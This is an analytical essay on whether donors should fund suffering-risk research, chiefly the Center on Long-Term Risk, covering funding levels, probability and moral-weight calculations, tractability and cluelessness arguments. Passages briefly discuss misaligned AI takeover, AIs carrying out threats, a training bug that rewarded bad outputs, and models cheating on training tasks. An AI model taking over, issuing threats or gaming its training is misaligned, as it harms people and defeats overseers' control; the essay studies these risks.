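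The wider field has plenty of money. SFF had expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and ended up with $63.6 million. The Transformative AI Fund expects much more money soon and too few organisations to use it. Mowshowitz predicts something similar, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be able to sell their shares. If CLR is short of money, it is because few donors want to support it or few have time to evaluate it.

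More donors wouldn't necessarily help if there weren't enough good people to hire. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) runs a fund for outside researchers, and its *CLR Fund* page invites applications from people of any background who could do high-quality work relevant to s-risks. To avoid a conflict of interest, the fund can't give money to CLR itself. An unspent balance would therefore show that good outside projects were scarce, but not that CLR had enough money to pay its own staff.

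Managers may be even harder to find than researchers. Mowshowitz sees a clear shortage of leadership and management talent across the charitable sector. This would especially hurt s-risk groups, which are so small that losing one director can disrupt most of their work.

If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, $400,000 would pay for fewer than three. CLR could very likely find three people worth paying, if only by keeping some of those it already has, so a donor with $10,000 can reasonably assume that CLR is short of money. But $10 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, would pay for 66 researchers, more than the entire field had when 80,000 Hours estimated its size in 2022. A donor with that much would first have to find people to hire.

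## How likely the worst outcomes are and how much they count

A donor choosing between CLR and a group that tries to prevent human extinction might turn CLR down for either of two reasons. The donor may think a future worse than extinction is too improbable to worry about. Or they may think it is likely enough to worry about, but that the suffering in it matters less than all the happiness that extinction would prevent. New evidence about people or technology could change the first opinion, while the second is a moral judgement about how much suffering counts.

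The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, thinks the very worst futures are unlikely, and he gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness.

### The case for a low probability

MacAskill's main argument for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is that people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. He thinks even atrocities have mostly been a means to something else or a side effect. Sadists, too, may partly be trying to keep power or signal their status. Persson and Savulescu quote this argument in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) to criticise it.

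If this is right, plenty of people will work towards an excellent future and hardly anyone towards a hellish one. MacAskill concludes that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst. He grants that the worst future would be more bad than the best would be good, because the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good. He still thinks the difference in likelihood gives us some reason to expect the future to be good on balance.

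A related argument holds that enormously rich people with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything on it, because selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy while moral aims can absorb any amount of money. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether longtermists should care only about existential risk, objects that they might instead hoard galaxies as others collect stamps, or build endless temples to a favourite god. This objection is fairly reassuring for someone worried about s-risks, because a galaxy full of temples would be a terrible waste but would be worse than extinction only if building them involved a lot of suffering.

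The argument from motives is strongest for the very worst futures, which somebody would probably have to design. But a future can be worse than extinction and still be far better than the worst possible one. Persson and Savulescu point out that even if the best future is more likely than the worst, some moderately bad future could be more likely than either.

### Suffering without cruelty

Persson and Savulescu accept what MacAskill says about motives but argue that harming people is much easier than helping them. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd and kill many people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. Living things and societies depend on many parts working together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People also favour themselves and those close to them, and will often harm strangers for smaller benefits. Persson and Savulescu conclude that mistakes and side effects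 could lead to a hellish future, while a paradise would be harder to bring about.

This is more convincing about catastrophes in general than about s-risks. Car attacks, nuclear wars and engineered pandemics mostly kill people, and the dead don't suffer. Astronomical suffering requires a huge number of victims who stay alive, or keep running if they are digital, for a long time. That uses resources, so somebody needs a reason to keep supplying them.

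Many of the s-risk researchers' examples include a reason why someone might cause suffering. DiGiovanni suggests that an advanced civilisation might simulate the evolution of life in great detail to predict what aliens are like and avoid dangerous encounters with them. The simulated animals would suffer from predation and disease, and sparing them would take effort and make the simulation less accurate. People who love wild nature might also spread it to other planets, along with the suffering in it.

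MacAskill also takes indifference seriously. In August 2022 he asked listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to imagine the Romans developing very powerful AI. Because the Romans accepted slavery and had no ideal of moral impartiality, the vast majority of future beings might be slaves, and "not necessarily happy ones", even if the Romans kept the AI under control. AI systems today are also property, and MacAskill said that in some sense they will remain so indefinitely by default. He thinks our morals are better than the Romans' but still very far from the best.

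Whether such a future would be worse than extinction depends partly on how hard it is to design digital minds that work without suffering. DiGiovanni accepts that this s-risk is unlikely by default if it's very easy. An owner has no reason to make digital workers miserable if contented ones are just as cheap and productive. If designing such minds is difficult, some owners won't bother. Nobody knows how difficult it is, so a confident estimate in either direction would be premature.

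### Suffering on purpose

Retribution is a harder case for MacAskill's argument. Few people want to hurt others indiscriminately, but DiGiovanni notes that many think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them. Someone who believes this regards the suffering as just, so they can pursue it for its own sake while sincerely trying to do good. The rarity of people who pursue evil as such therefore doesn't protect anyone from people who believe in retribution. A dictator with advanced technology and a long list of enemies could punish them indefinitely.

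The motives of ordinary people also matter less if one person holds all the power. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, a society under a permanent global dictator could turn out anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wants. If cruel people are unusually good at gaining power, as some s-risk researchers fear, the fact that few people are cruel is only somewhat reassuring.

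AI systems could acquire harmful aims by accident. An AI that doesn't care about people at all would probably be indifferent to their suffering, but one with almost the right values would attend closely to suffering and might get something badly wrong. As an example of such a near miss, DiGiovanni describes a language model that OpenAI meant to train to avoid outputs people rated poorly. A bug made the training reward those outputs instead. The error was harmless. It shows that such mistakes happen, but it's weaker evidence that one would go unnoticed in a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk, because more drastic errors should be easier to spot during testing.

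DiGiovanni's other argument, which Hilton also mentions, is that value may be harder to create than disvalue. For example, if a utopia needed five things, each with an independent 50% chance, all five would occur only about 3% of the time. But most of the other 97% of futures could still be pleasant places that lack, say, beauty or justice. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the future will be wonderful, but a weaker reason to expect it to be terrible.

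DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. There is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards other goals. The researchers and the optimists therefore seem to agree that extinction is more likely, and disagree mainly about how much more likely it is.

### Threats

A threat can produce suffering that neither side wants. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Because she knows Bob cares, Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat lots of animals, even if she wouldn't enjoy hurting them. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he'll probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

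This is awkward for Forethought, because the essay's main hope for the future is that groups with different values will trade. People who care about digital minds, for instance, could pay everyone else to treat them well. But a group that can bargain can usually also threaten, and a group that cares deeply about something is a better target. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help people trade even if they don't trust each other. The same technology could presumably help Alice make her threats credible.

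A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, and carrying one out after it fails usually leaves the threatener worse off. The amount of suffering from threats therefore depends on how often bargaining fails, and DiGiovanni thinks it could fail even between very rational AIs.

MacAskill (2025) gives a calculation in a footnote to *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose that carrying out threats uses 1% of all future resources in the worst way possible. If happiness and suffering weigh the same, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one because those resources don't produce happiness and one because they produce suffering. But if suffering weighs 100 times as much, 100 units of suffering outweigh the remaining 99 units of happiness, and the future is worse than nothing.

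MacAskill estimates in unpublished draft work that suffering should weigh about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. At those weights, threats would have to use up 9% to 20% of all resources before the future became worse than extinction.

Some other moral views are more sensitive to carried-out threats. On one, additional happiness adds less and less value once there is a lot of it, while additional suffering is just as bad however much there already is. On this view, even if only a small share of threats were carried out in a very large future, they would probably outweigh everything good.

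The probability someone gives to outcomes worse than extinction should depend partly on how much moral weight they give suffering. Anyone who gives suffering more weight has to count more futures as worse than extinction, and so should consider such outcomes more likely.

Forethought doesn't estimate how likely threats are. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject much, despite its importance. They say little has been written about it publicly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them. They still conclude that it's worth trying hard to prevent threats even if this requires sacrifices, which brings these outsiders quite close to CLR's view of what matters. A companion article, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that preventing threats might be quite hard.

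### Published estimates

Anyone hoping to settle the matter by looking up the probabilities will be disappointed. The available figures mostly concern other things.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, speaking to 80,000 Hours, 2022 | About 3% | A takeover by misaligned AI, with a 50% chance that it involves killing people |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Less than 20% | A near-total loss of the future's value this century, whether or not humans die out |
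| A rough estimate that Hilton cites | 1 in 330 | A stable totalitarian regime arising in the next 100 years |
| Hilton, 2022 | "Very low" | Outcomes worse than extinction |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | "Much less likely" than extinction | The worst s-risks |

Only the last two are about the right kind of outcome, and neither is a number. "Very low" could mean 1% or 0.001%.

MacAskill's 2022 figure covers only AI and his 2025 figure covers every catastrophe of that size, so the difference between them doesn't show that he became more pessimistic. He also chose a round number in 2025 to illustrate an argument, though he says it is close to his view. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, which could be worthless, quite good or full of suffering. Part of the probability of a takeover may therefore count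 towards the probability of s-risks.

Estimates of extinction risk usually cover this century or the next hundred years, while an s-risk might only become possible once people or machines have settled other planets. A fair comparison would use the probability that events this century make each outcome unavoidable.

Michael Aird, who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates and last updated it in May 2023, gives similar warnings. Even estimates in the same category often differ in the time period they cover, or in whether they include existential catastrophes other than extinction. They are also unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen each other's figures or talked to each other at length. Ten similar estimates may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones.

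### The break-even sum

Invented numbers can at least show how much the missing probability matters. Suppose that extinction has a 10% chance and a worse-than-extinction outcome has a 0.1% chance. The first figure isn't outlandish, since 80,000 Hours' interviewer told MacAskill that many people now put the risk of extinction within their lifetime, or the next hundred years, at 10% or more. Suppose also that a grant of a certain size would cut either risk by a hundredth of its current level. This is a big assumption, because one risk may be much harder to reduce than the other.

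Spent on extinction, the grant lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference. Spent on the terrible future, it lowers the risk from 0.1% to 0.099% and has a 1 in 100,000 chance. For the two grants to do the same amount of good, the terrible future has to be about 100 times as far below extinction as a good future is above it. (The exact figure is 99 if a good future takes the terrible one's place, and 100 if extinction does.)

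How far below extinction the terrible future lies depends on how much suffering it contains, *S*, and on how heavily the evaluator weighs suffering compared with happiness, *w*. If a good future contains an amount of happiness *H*, the grants break even when

$$w \times \frac{S}{H} \approx \frac{\text{chance of extinction}}{\text{chance of the terrible future}}$$

In the table, the terrible future is assumed to contain as much suffering as the good one contains happiness, and the chance of extinction is still 10%. Each number is the good done by the s-risk grant divided by the good done by the extinction grant, so the s-risk grant does more good wherever the number is above 1.

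| Chance of the terrible future | Suffering weighs the same | 10 times as much | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 1 |

A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, prefers the extinction grant in every row and would switch only if the chance of the terrible future were about 5%. Few of the arguments above could plausibly persuade anyone that the chance is that high. Someone who accepts MacAskill's weights would switch at about 2% with a weight of 4 and at about 0.9% with a weight of 10. At a weight of 100, a chance of 0.1% is enough.

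People who give suffering a moderate weight therefore have the most to learn from research on how likely s-risks are. For someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, any probability above zero is enough to justify funding, provided money can reduce it. The same is roughly true of people who see no value in creating happy lives. To them, a good future is hardly better than extinction, apart from the harm extinction would do to people already alive.

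### What the simple version leaves out

Good futures would probably contain some suffering as well. If there is one unit of suffering for every 100 units of happiness, then for someone who weighs suffering 50 times as heavily, the suffering cancels half the value of the good future. At the original probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the two grants are then about equally valuable, so the break-even weight falls from about 100 to about 50. At a weight of 100, the good future has no net value, so there is no reason to save humanity for its sake.

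If humans went extinct, others might also take their place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if all life on Earth disappeared, he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements did as well as humans, preventing extinction could be worth about 75% less than it seems. The terrible future then only has to be about 24 times as bad as the good one is good, compared with an empty universe. But the replacements might also create terrible futures.

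A lower chance of extinction also reduces the required ratio. MacAskill's 2022 figures imply an extinction risk of about 1.5% from AI takeover, since he thought only half of such takeovers would involve killing people. If AI takeover were the only extinction risk, the required ratio would be 15 instead of 100.

The relative size of the two futures may matter most. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives, it will achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose it achieves exactly 10%, and the terrible future contains as much suffering as the *best* feasible future contains happiness. The terrible future then contains ten times as much suffering as the expected future contains happiness. This lowers the break-even weight to about 10, the top of MacAskill's range.

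But a future that bad would have to turn resources into suffering about as efficiently as the best future turns them into happiness. Carelessness probably wouldn't do that, because a civilisation that mistreats its digital workers wants their work and has no reason to maximise their pain. Suffering on that scale would more likely come from sadism or from someone carrying out a threat. MacAskill's argument from motives gives some reason for optimism about sadism, and what a threatener loses by carrying out a threat gives some reason for optimism about threats. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the probability of a careless future with the severity of a cruel one.

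MacAskill might not choose the extinction grant either. *Better Futures* argues that making good futures better is comparable in priority to ensuring survival. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would be 10% as good as it could be if we survive, guaranteeing survival would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every future in which we survive as good as possible would gain 72%.

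On the same scale, eliminating a 0.1% chance of the enormous terrible future just described, with suffering weighed 10 times as heavily as happiness, would gain about 1%. This is half as much as guaranteeing survival would gain, and about a seventieth of the 72% gain from perfecting the futures in which humanity survives. To match that 72%, the chance of the terrible future would have to be about 7%. MacAskill suspects that improving the futures in which humanity survives is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, although he is "far from certain". This is partly because of his moral weights, but he also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks s-risks seem hard to reduce.

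## Whether anyone can predictably reduce the risk

Several people on the EA Forum have explained in more detail than MacAskill why s-risks might be hard to reduce, usually while arguing more broadly that nobody can steer the far future.

### The argument from intractability

Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that improving the futures in which humanity survives is much less tractable than preventing extinction. The argument has four steps:

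1. People have a good idea of what could cause extinction and at least some idea of how to avoid it, if only by not causing it. The possible futures after survival are open-ended, and hardly anyone has explored them.
2. Technology, society and morality interact in complex ways. The more complex a system is, the less control anyone has over it, especially over several centuries.
3. Most interventions would plausibly help in some futures and do harm in others, and nobody is likely to know how probable or important each of those futures is.
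4. There is very little evidence about what works to guide civilisations over long periods, except for avoiding extinction.

None of this is specifically about s-risks, but it applies to them because reducing s-risks is one of many ways to improve the future without preventing extinction. Some steps apply better than others. The future's open-endedness is a bigger problem for someone trying to make it excellent than for someone trying to rule out a few terrible outcomes. Davidmanheim objects that there is no single "control knob" for the value of the future, but a researcher trying to stop AI systems from carrying out threats isn't looking for one.

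The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for s-risk work than for most attempts to improve the future, because nobody can point to an s-risk that someone prevented. In the comments, NickLaing listed movements that did improve the future, including those to abolish slavery, give women the vote and ban poison gas. These movements mostly worked by changing laws and norms in their own time, so people could see whether they had succeeded.

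NickLaing also thought that work aimed at the future loses value exponentially and is almost meaningless after 20 years. Work that lost a fifth of its effect every year, for example, would have about 1% left by then. But the abolition of slavery has lasted far longer, so some changes evidently don't fade this way. This is mildly encouraging for CRS's work on values and political institutions, but less relevant to CLR's research on bargaining between AI systems that don't exist yet.

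### Is preventing extinction an exception?

NunoSempere also objected to Davidmanheim's exception for extinction, pointing out that the paper Davidmanheim had cited on the causes of extinction says any such cause would have to be historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented. Davidmanheim replied that the paper concentrates on dangers that humans create, and that these are the important ones. That may be so, but a list of plausible causes isn't evidence that any particular precaution works.

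Another commenter, tylermjohn, argued that anyone who highly values preventing extinction must have some view of what the survivors will do with the future. Davidmanheim disagreed, arguing that people can care about the next two or three centuries without caring much about what comes later.

This is a good defence of the exception for some people. An event that kills everyone would be terrible for those alive today, so preventing it has a benefit that doesn't depend on predicting the far future. Most s-risk work lacks such a benefit because most of the possible victims don't exist yet. But a longtermist who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of trillions of future lives can't use this defence. They have to predict whether those lives will be good, which is the kind of prediction Davidmanheim considers infeasible.

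### The 2025 debate

The post was part of an EA Forum debate week held from March 17 to 23, 2025. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) invited users to vote on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. The question concerned the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two, so voters had to consider tractability. Reducing s-risks counted as increasing the value of the future, as did preventing immortal dictators and permanent pre-industrial poverty.

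In EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, "we" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. If AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives, that would not count as extinction. One participant noted on the debate's page that this definition put most AI safety work on the same side as s-risk work. Some voters followed the definition, including finm, who put the chance of extinction in this sense far below 1% this century. WilliamKiely deliberately ignored it and voted on the ordinary meaning. Two people who wanted more AI alignment research could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

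The forum's round-up, *Best of*, presents the final vote as a picture, with no tally or average in the text. Readers could learn little about s-risks from a tally anyway, given the confusion over definitions.

The voters' comments in Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*, are more informative. Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction "but much less tractable". Linch and Bella also gave tractability as their main reason for favouring work on extinction, and Tremlett was unconvinced that other longtermist work was tractable. But zdgroff suspected that improving the future was not that much harder, and suggested designing political processes for digital minds.

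Many people who worried about terrible futures explained how bad these would be, but few explained how to prevent them. Tejas Subramaniam doubted that work on many s-risk scenarios was particularly tractable now. JoA had joined effective altruism mainly because of work related to CRS, but was very uncertain whether anyone could improve the far future, partly because of recent posts by researchers at CLR.

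One participant objected to the whole question, arguing that there are "few interventions that are predictably differentiated along those lines". Darren McKee, for example, thought that promoting democracy would help with both aims and that it was unclear which it would help more. Dan_Keys compared the situation to a serious car crash, which is bad both because it might kill you and because it might ruin your life if you survive. A driver doesn't need to decide which is the better reason to drive carefully. According to another post on the EA Forum page, activities that serve both aims have more leverage over the quality of the future than those that only try to improve it.

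A donor who accepts this might fund general AI safety work and ignore the s-risk specialists. The specialists could reply that their projects are among the few exceptions. A surrogate goal, for instance, is meant to make failed threats harmless and probably has little effect on the chance of extinction. SiebeRozendal made a similar point about digital sentience, which he considered the most distinctive way to improve the future without much affecting extinction risk. The objection is therefore a reason to expect few such projects, but not to reject the ones that exist. However, a project with only one purpose offers no other benefit if it fails or backfires.

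### What an unknown sign costs

The possibility of doing harm is the most damaging part of the argument from intractability. Suppose an action does an amount of good *V* if it helps and an equal amount of harm if it doesn't, and the probability that it helps is *p*. Its expected value is

$$pV - (1-p)V = (2p-1)V$$

If an action has a 55% chance of reducing the risk and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if the action were certain to help. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, the expected value at those odds is negative.

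| Probability of helping | Value kept if the harm equals the benefit | Value kept if the harm is twice the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | −50% |
| 0.55 | 10% | −35% |
| 0.60 | 20% | −20% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 70% |

Losing nine tenths of its value needn't rule out a project if the stakes are high enough, and lowers its score by only two points on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale. In the earlier comparison of two grants, the s-risk grant matched the extinction grant only if the terrible future was about 100 times as far below extinction as a good future is above it. If the s-risk grant keeps a tenth of its value and the extinction grant keeps its full value, the required ratio rises to 1,000. But if the extinction grant has a 0.6 chance of helping and otherwise does equal harm, the ratio is only 200. An evaluator who applies this discount only to s-risk work will exaggerate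 the difference between the two grants.

The bigger problem is that small errors matter a lot when the probability is close to a half. If the true figure is 0.45 instead of 0.55, an expected gain of 10% becomes an expected loss of 10%. 80,000 Hours' points can't show an expected loss, because a logarithmic scale can't represent negative values.

Research can be very valuable when an action might help or do harm. Suppose an action has a 55% chance of helping, which is worth 100 units, and a 45% chance of doing harm, which is worth minus 100. Acting immediately is worth 10 units on average. If researchers first do a study that is right 70% of the time, for helpful and harmful actions alike, and go ahead only if the result is favourable, the average rises to 25 units. Helpful actions add 38.5, and harmful ones that the study wrongly approves subtract 13.5. A perfect study would raise the average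 to 55.

This is a good argument for studying s-risks before trying to do much about them. But it assumes that research can identify what would reduce the risk better than chance, which is hard to check when the consequences are centuries away. If it can't, the researchers should ignore their findings, and they will have wasted their time.

### CLR's two routes

In the guide written for CLR, DiGiovanni accepts that the far future might be too uncertain to tell which actions reduce s-risks. Small improvements also might not compound over the centuries, because unpredictable events could stop or reverse them. DiGiovanni suggests two ways around the problem.

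One approach is to prevent the world from getting locked into a bad state. DiGiovanni calls a state that would last for a very long time, if not forever, a persistent state. An AI that defeated its competitors might create one, because an agent with a goal has a reason to make sure its successors keep it. Because such a state would last, people today would only have to predict how their actions affect which state the world enters, not everything that happens afterwards.

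Some of Davidmanheim's critics made a similar argument. tylermjohn argued that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals that could overcome nearly any obstacle and determine what happens in the parts of the universe we can reach. Derek Shiller extended this to institutions, arguing that past attempts to shape the long term failed because people's goals drifted and outside events intervened, but that better technology might let institutions perpetuate themselves.

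Davidmanheim answered that this was an argument for AI alignment, which most people would consider closer to preventing extinction. He also thought that without much more progress, powerful agents with simple goals would guarantee a really bad outcome. But if AI could lock in a really bad outcome, influencing which goals it gets matters a great deal, as s-risk researchers believe.

The possibility of lock-in is a good reply to the worry about complexity, because it shortens the period that predictions have to cover. But to tell whether a particular action helps, someone still has to know which persistent states are worse, and DiGiovanni admits that this may be very difficult. Keeping humans in charge of space settlement might prevent an indifferent AI from running trillions of suffering programs, or it might let a vengeful dictator rule a galaxy. A civilisation could also drift into a bad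 state without any decisive moment at which to intervene.

CLR's other route is to put later generations, who will know more about s-risks, in a better position to prevent them. For example, people today could promote norms against actions that risk causing immense suffering. This leaves some of the hardest decisions until people have better information, as waiting for a more accurate study does in the example above.

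Even helping later people reduce s-risks could backfire. DiGiovanni says it requires finding interventions that don't also make it easier to increase those risks. For example, a norm against causing suffering looks fairly safe but could make a society more vulnerable to threats.

Later people also need enough power to use what they inherit. Elsewhere in the guide, DiGiovanni discusses the argument that preventing extinction should come first because it gives humanity time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni objects that in futures with s-risks, typical human values tend to have lost control, perhaps because AI has disempowered everyone or because distant civilisations can't coordinate. The same objection applies to equipping later people, because they couldn't help in many of the futures that most need it.

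DiGiovanni suggests that targeted measures, such as designing AI systems to be less prone to destructive conflict, may backfire less often than broad ones because they have fewer unintended effects. Broad measures, such as building more stable political institutions, could improve a wider range of futures. Both CLR approaches could reduce the uncertainty about whether an intervention helps or harms, but neither removes it.

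### Gloor's appeal to alignment researchers

Lukas Gloor, who used to work at CLR, agrees with the critics that reducing s-risks is unusually hard. In most charitable research, people start with a problem and look for ways to fix it. Gloor and others started with outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, then looked for the most likely ways they could happen. This procedure doesn't favour problems that people can solve. It also makes bias more likely, because someone who looks for reasons to expect a disaster may find them too convincing.

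S-risk researchers also have to predict further ahead than most AI safety researchers. They need to anticipate what very powerful AI will be like and then how it will behave in a drastically changed world. Gloor thinks this goes so far beyond what studies of skilled forecasters cover that there is only very fragile support for thinking it can work.

He nevertheless suggests a way to rely less on detailed forecasts. Agents tend to pursue the same objectives in many different circumstances, so influencing the next generation of powerful AI systems could have fairly predictable effects even if we can't predict their circumstances. Designers could, for instance, keep an AI's goals far from any goal that, with a small error, would lead to something worse than extinction. They could also try to avoid creating spiteful systems, or systems with so little to lose that they bargain recklessly.

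All of this requires a good understanding of how the systems work. Gloor argues that alignment researchers are therefore better placed to do it than the people who first worked on s-risks, whose main advantage was their motivation. He encourages those interested in the big picture to look out for opportunities, though he accepts that it may be too early to design specific safeguards. CLR later moved towards the kind of work he wanted with its experiments on malicious behaviour in language models.

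Gloor finds it hard to say whether additional work on ordinary AI alignment increases or reduces s-risks on balance, particularly since AI companies would try to align their systems anyway. Such work makes a fully aligned AI more likely, but it could also replace failures that are far off target with near misses, which may be worse.

His solution is to combine alignment work with targeted safeguards. Suppose the alignment work could raise or lower s-risks by up to 2 units, and the safeguards lower them by 5. Together they lower s-risks by at least 3 units, so nobody needs to know whether the alignment work alone raises or lowers them.

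This only works if researchers know the sign of the safeguards' effect, meaning whether they reduce or increase s-risks. If the safeguards have a 0.55 chance of working and would otherwise do equal harm, their expected benefit is 0.5 units, and the alignment work could easily outweigh it. Gloor acknowledges that researchers would need to find design features that reliably go with fewer s-risks, and that even the best-placed people might find the problem intractable. His argument narrows the sign objection to a more technical question, which alignment researchers have a better chance of answering than anyone else.

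### Two ways to be wrong

CLR has since tried to analyse how its own projects could backfire. *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a November 2025 memo by DiGiovanni based on a framework by Anni Leskelä, separates two conditions. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would do good overall. It has implementation robustness if it would change the target in that direction without side effects that might outweigh the benefit.

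DiGiovanni illustrates both kinds of failure with work on AI risk. Preventing an AI takeover may lack outcome robustness because it's unclear whether space settlement by humans would be better than settlement by misaligned AI. Safety measures may lack implementation robustness if they make AI companies complacent and a takeover more likely, or if they increase the chance of a great power war with new weapons.

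An example with invented numbers shows how these doubts combine. Suppose an evaluator is 66% confident that a project has the right target and, independently, 66% confident that it will push the target in the right direction. Ignoring side effects, the project helps if both judgements are right or both are wrong, because pushing a badly chosen target the wrong way also does good. The probability of this is 0.66² + 0.34², or about 0.55, which leaves a probability of about 0.45 that the project does harm. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the evaluator could therefore think fairly well of both parts of the project and still value it at only about a tenth of what it would be worth if it were certain to help.

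### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2025, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*) questions whether anyone can justify a figure like 0.55. People can't think of all the important consequences of their actions, and the possibilities they do think of are very coarse. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a future in which AI fills space with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni credits Clifton, CLR's former executive director, with key parts of the argument.

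One example is advocacy for digital minds. Suppose a campaigner discovers that this advocacy could help misaligned AI systems take over by winning them public sympathy. Whether this should make the campaigner more pessimistic about the effects nobody has thought of yet, and by how much, depends on how people come up with possibilities. They may notice reasons to act more readily than reasons not to, or the reverse, and nobody knows how to correct for this.

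DiGiovanni therefore replaces single estimates with ranges. In a worked example about AI control (preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals), the work could change by −2 to +1 percentage points the chance that rogue AIs lock in their values, and by −0.5 to +1 points the chance that benevolent humans lock in theirs. DiGiovanni made up these figures to show that the evidence doesn't justify narrower ranges. The work does good under some combinations of estimates and harm under others. Under DiGiovanni's rule, one action is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable estimate.

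Suppose an s-risk project's chance of helping could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Its expected value is then between −20% and 40% of its face value. DiGiovanni would consider it arbitrary to choose the midpoint, 10%. Any small extra benefit would be enough to justify the project if the probability were exactly 0.5, but with this wide range, it still leaves some estimates positive and others negative.

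In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) answers the main objections. One is that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new effect should change what people expect of the others, so there's no reason to assume a perfect balance. Another is that people's intuitions need only be slightly better than chance, which in effect defends 0.55. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences track the truth. Research on near-term forecasting offers weak support, but it's unclear how to weigh this evidence against possible biases and the extreme complexity of the consequences.

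A third objection is that people aren't clueless in everyday life, even though they never have a complete model of the consequences there either. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday problems much better, whereas altruists trying to improve the whole future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. The difference is real, but it's hard to say how poor someone's understanding must be before they should stop making estimates. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Reasonable people could disagree about when it does, and DiGiovanni admits to being "relatively confused" about some of the premises.

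This argument also applies to work on preventing extinction. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work could backfire, raises the same doubt about whether anyone can judge an intervention against existential risk from AI to be good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary call. An evaluator convinced by the argument has no more reason to fund extinction-risk work for its total long-run consequences than to fund CLR. They could still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. Someone who thinks it's acceptable to set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably prioritise near-term causes, while a more cautious donor might save the money until the situation is clearer.

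### How CLR is responding

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) itself hasn't suspended judgement about what to do. Its review of 2025 describes research on "strategic readiness", which means working out when and how to intervene robustly. CLR has studied when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and has drafted proposals that AI companies could adopt to make their future systems more likely to use such improvements. For 2026, it planned to identify the conditions for safely putting its main projects into practice and to watch for real-world developments that signal the right time. It hoped to hire one researcher for this work.

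CLR is right to ask these questions before trying to change how AI companies train their systems. But much of the research is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how strict the tests are or whether any project has failed one.

Some of the work on language models is easier to assess. CLR led research on inoculation prompting, the training technique that helps prevent emergent misalignment. Anthropic found that it also helps when the original bad behaviour is cheating on training tasks. So there is evidence that the technique changes today's models as intended, which covers part of implementation robustness. Nobody can run an experiment to show that making models less malicious now will reduce suffering in the distant future. Still, it's harder to think of ways in which malicious AI would be better than ways in which human space settlement could be worse than the alternative. Outsiders can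 therefore probably judge whether this project helps or harms with more confidence than they can for CLR's other projects.

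## How evaluators treat the lack of evidence

Nobody has observed an intervention reducing the risk of astronomical suffering. If an s-risk occurs, it will probably be too late to try something else. If it doesn't, nobody will know whether the work on it helped. A charity that hands out bed nets, by contrast, can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without nets and change its plans the following year.

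In *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, senior staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wrote that their best candidate interventions were either indirect, such as doing more research, or "non-robust", which meant that CLR should study them further before carrying them out. Eight years after the group began, its main approach to s-risks was therefore to do more research.

### Three responses

An evaluator who lacks evidence can refuse to fund work that gets no feedback, pay for research in the hope of finding something that works, or judge the people and their reasoning instead of the results.

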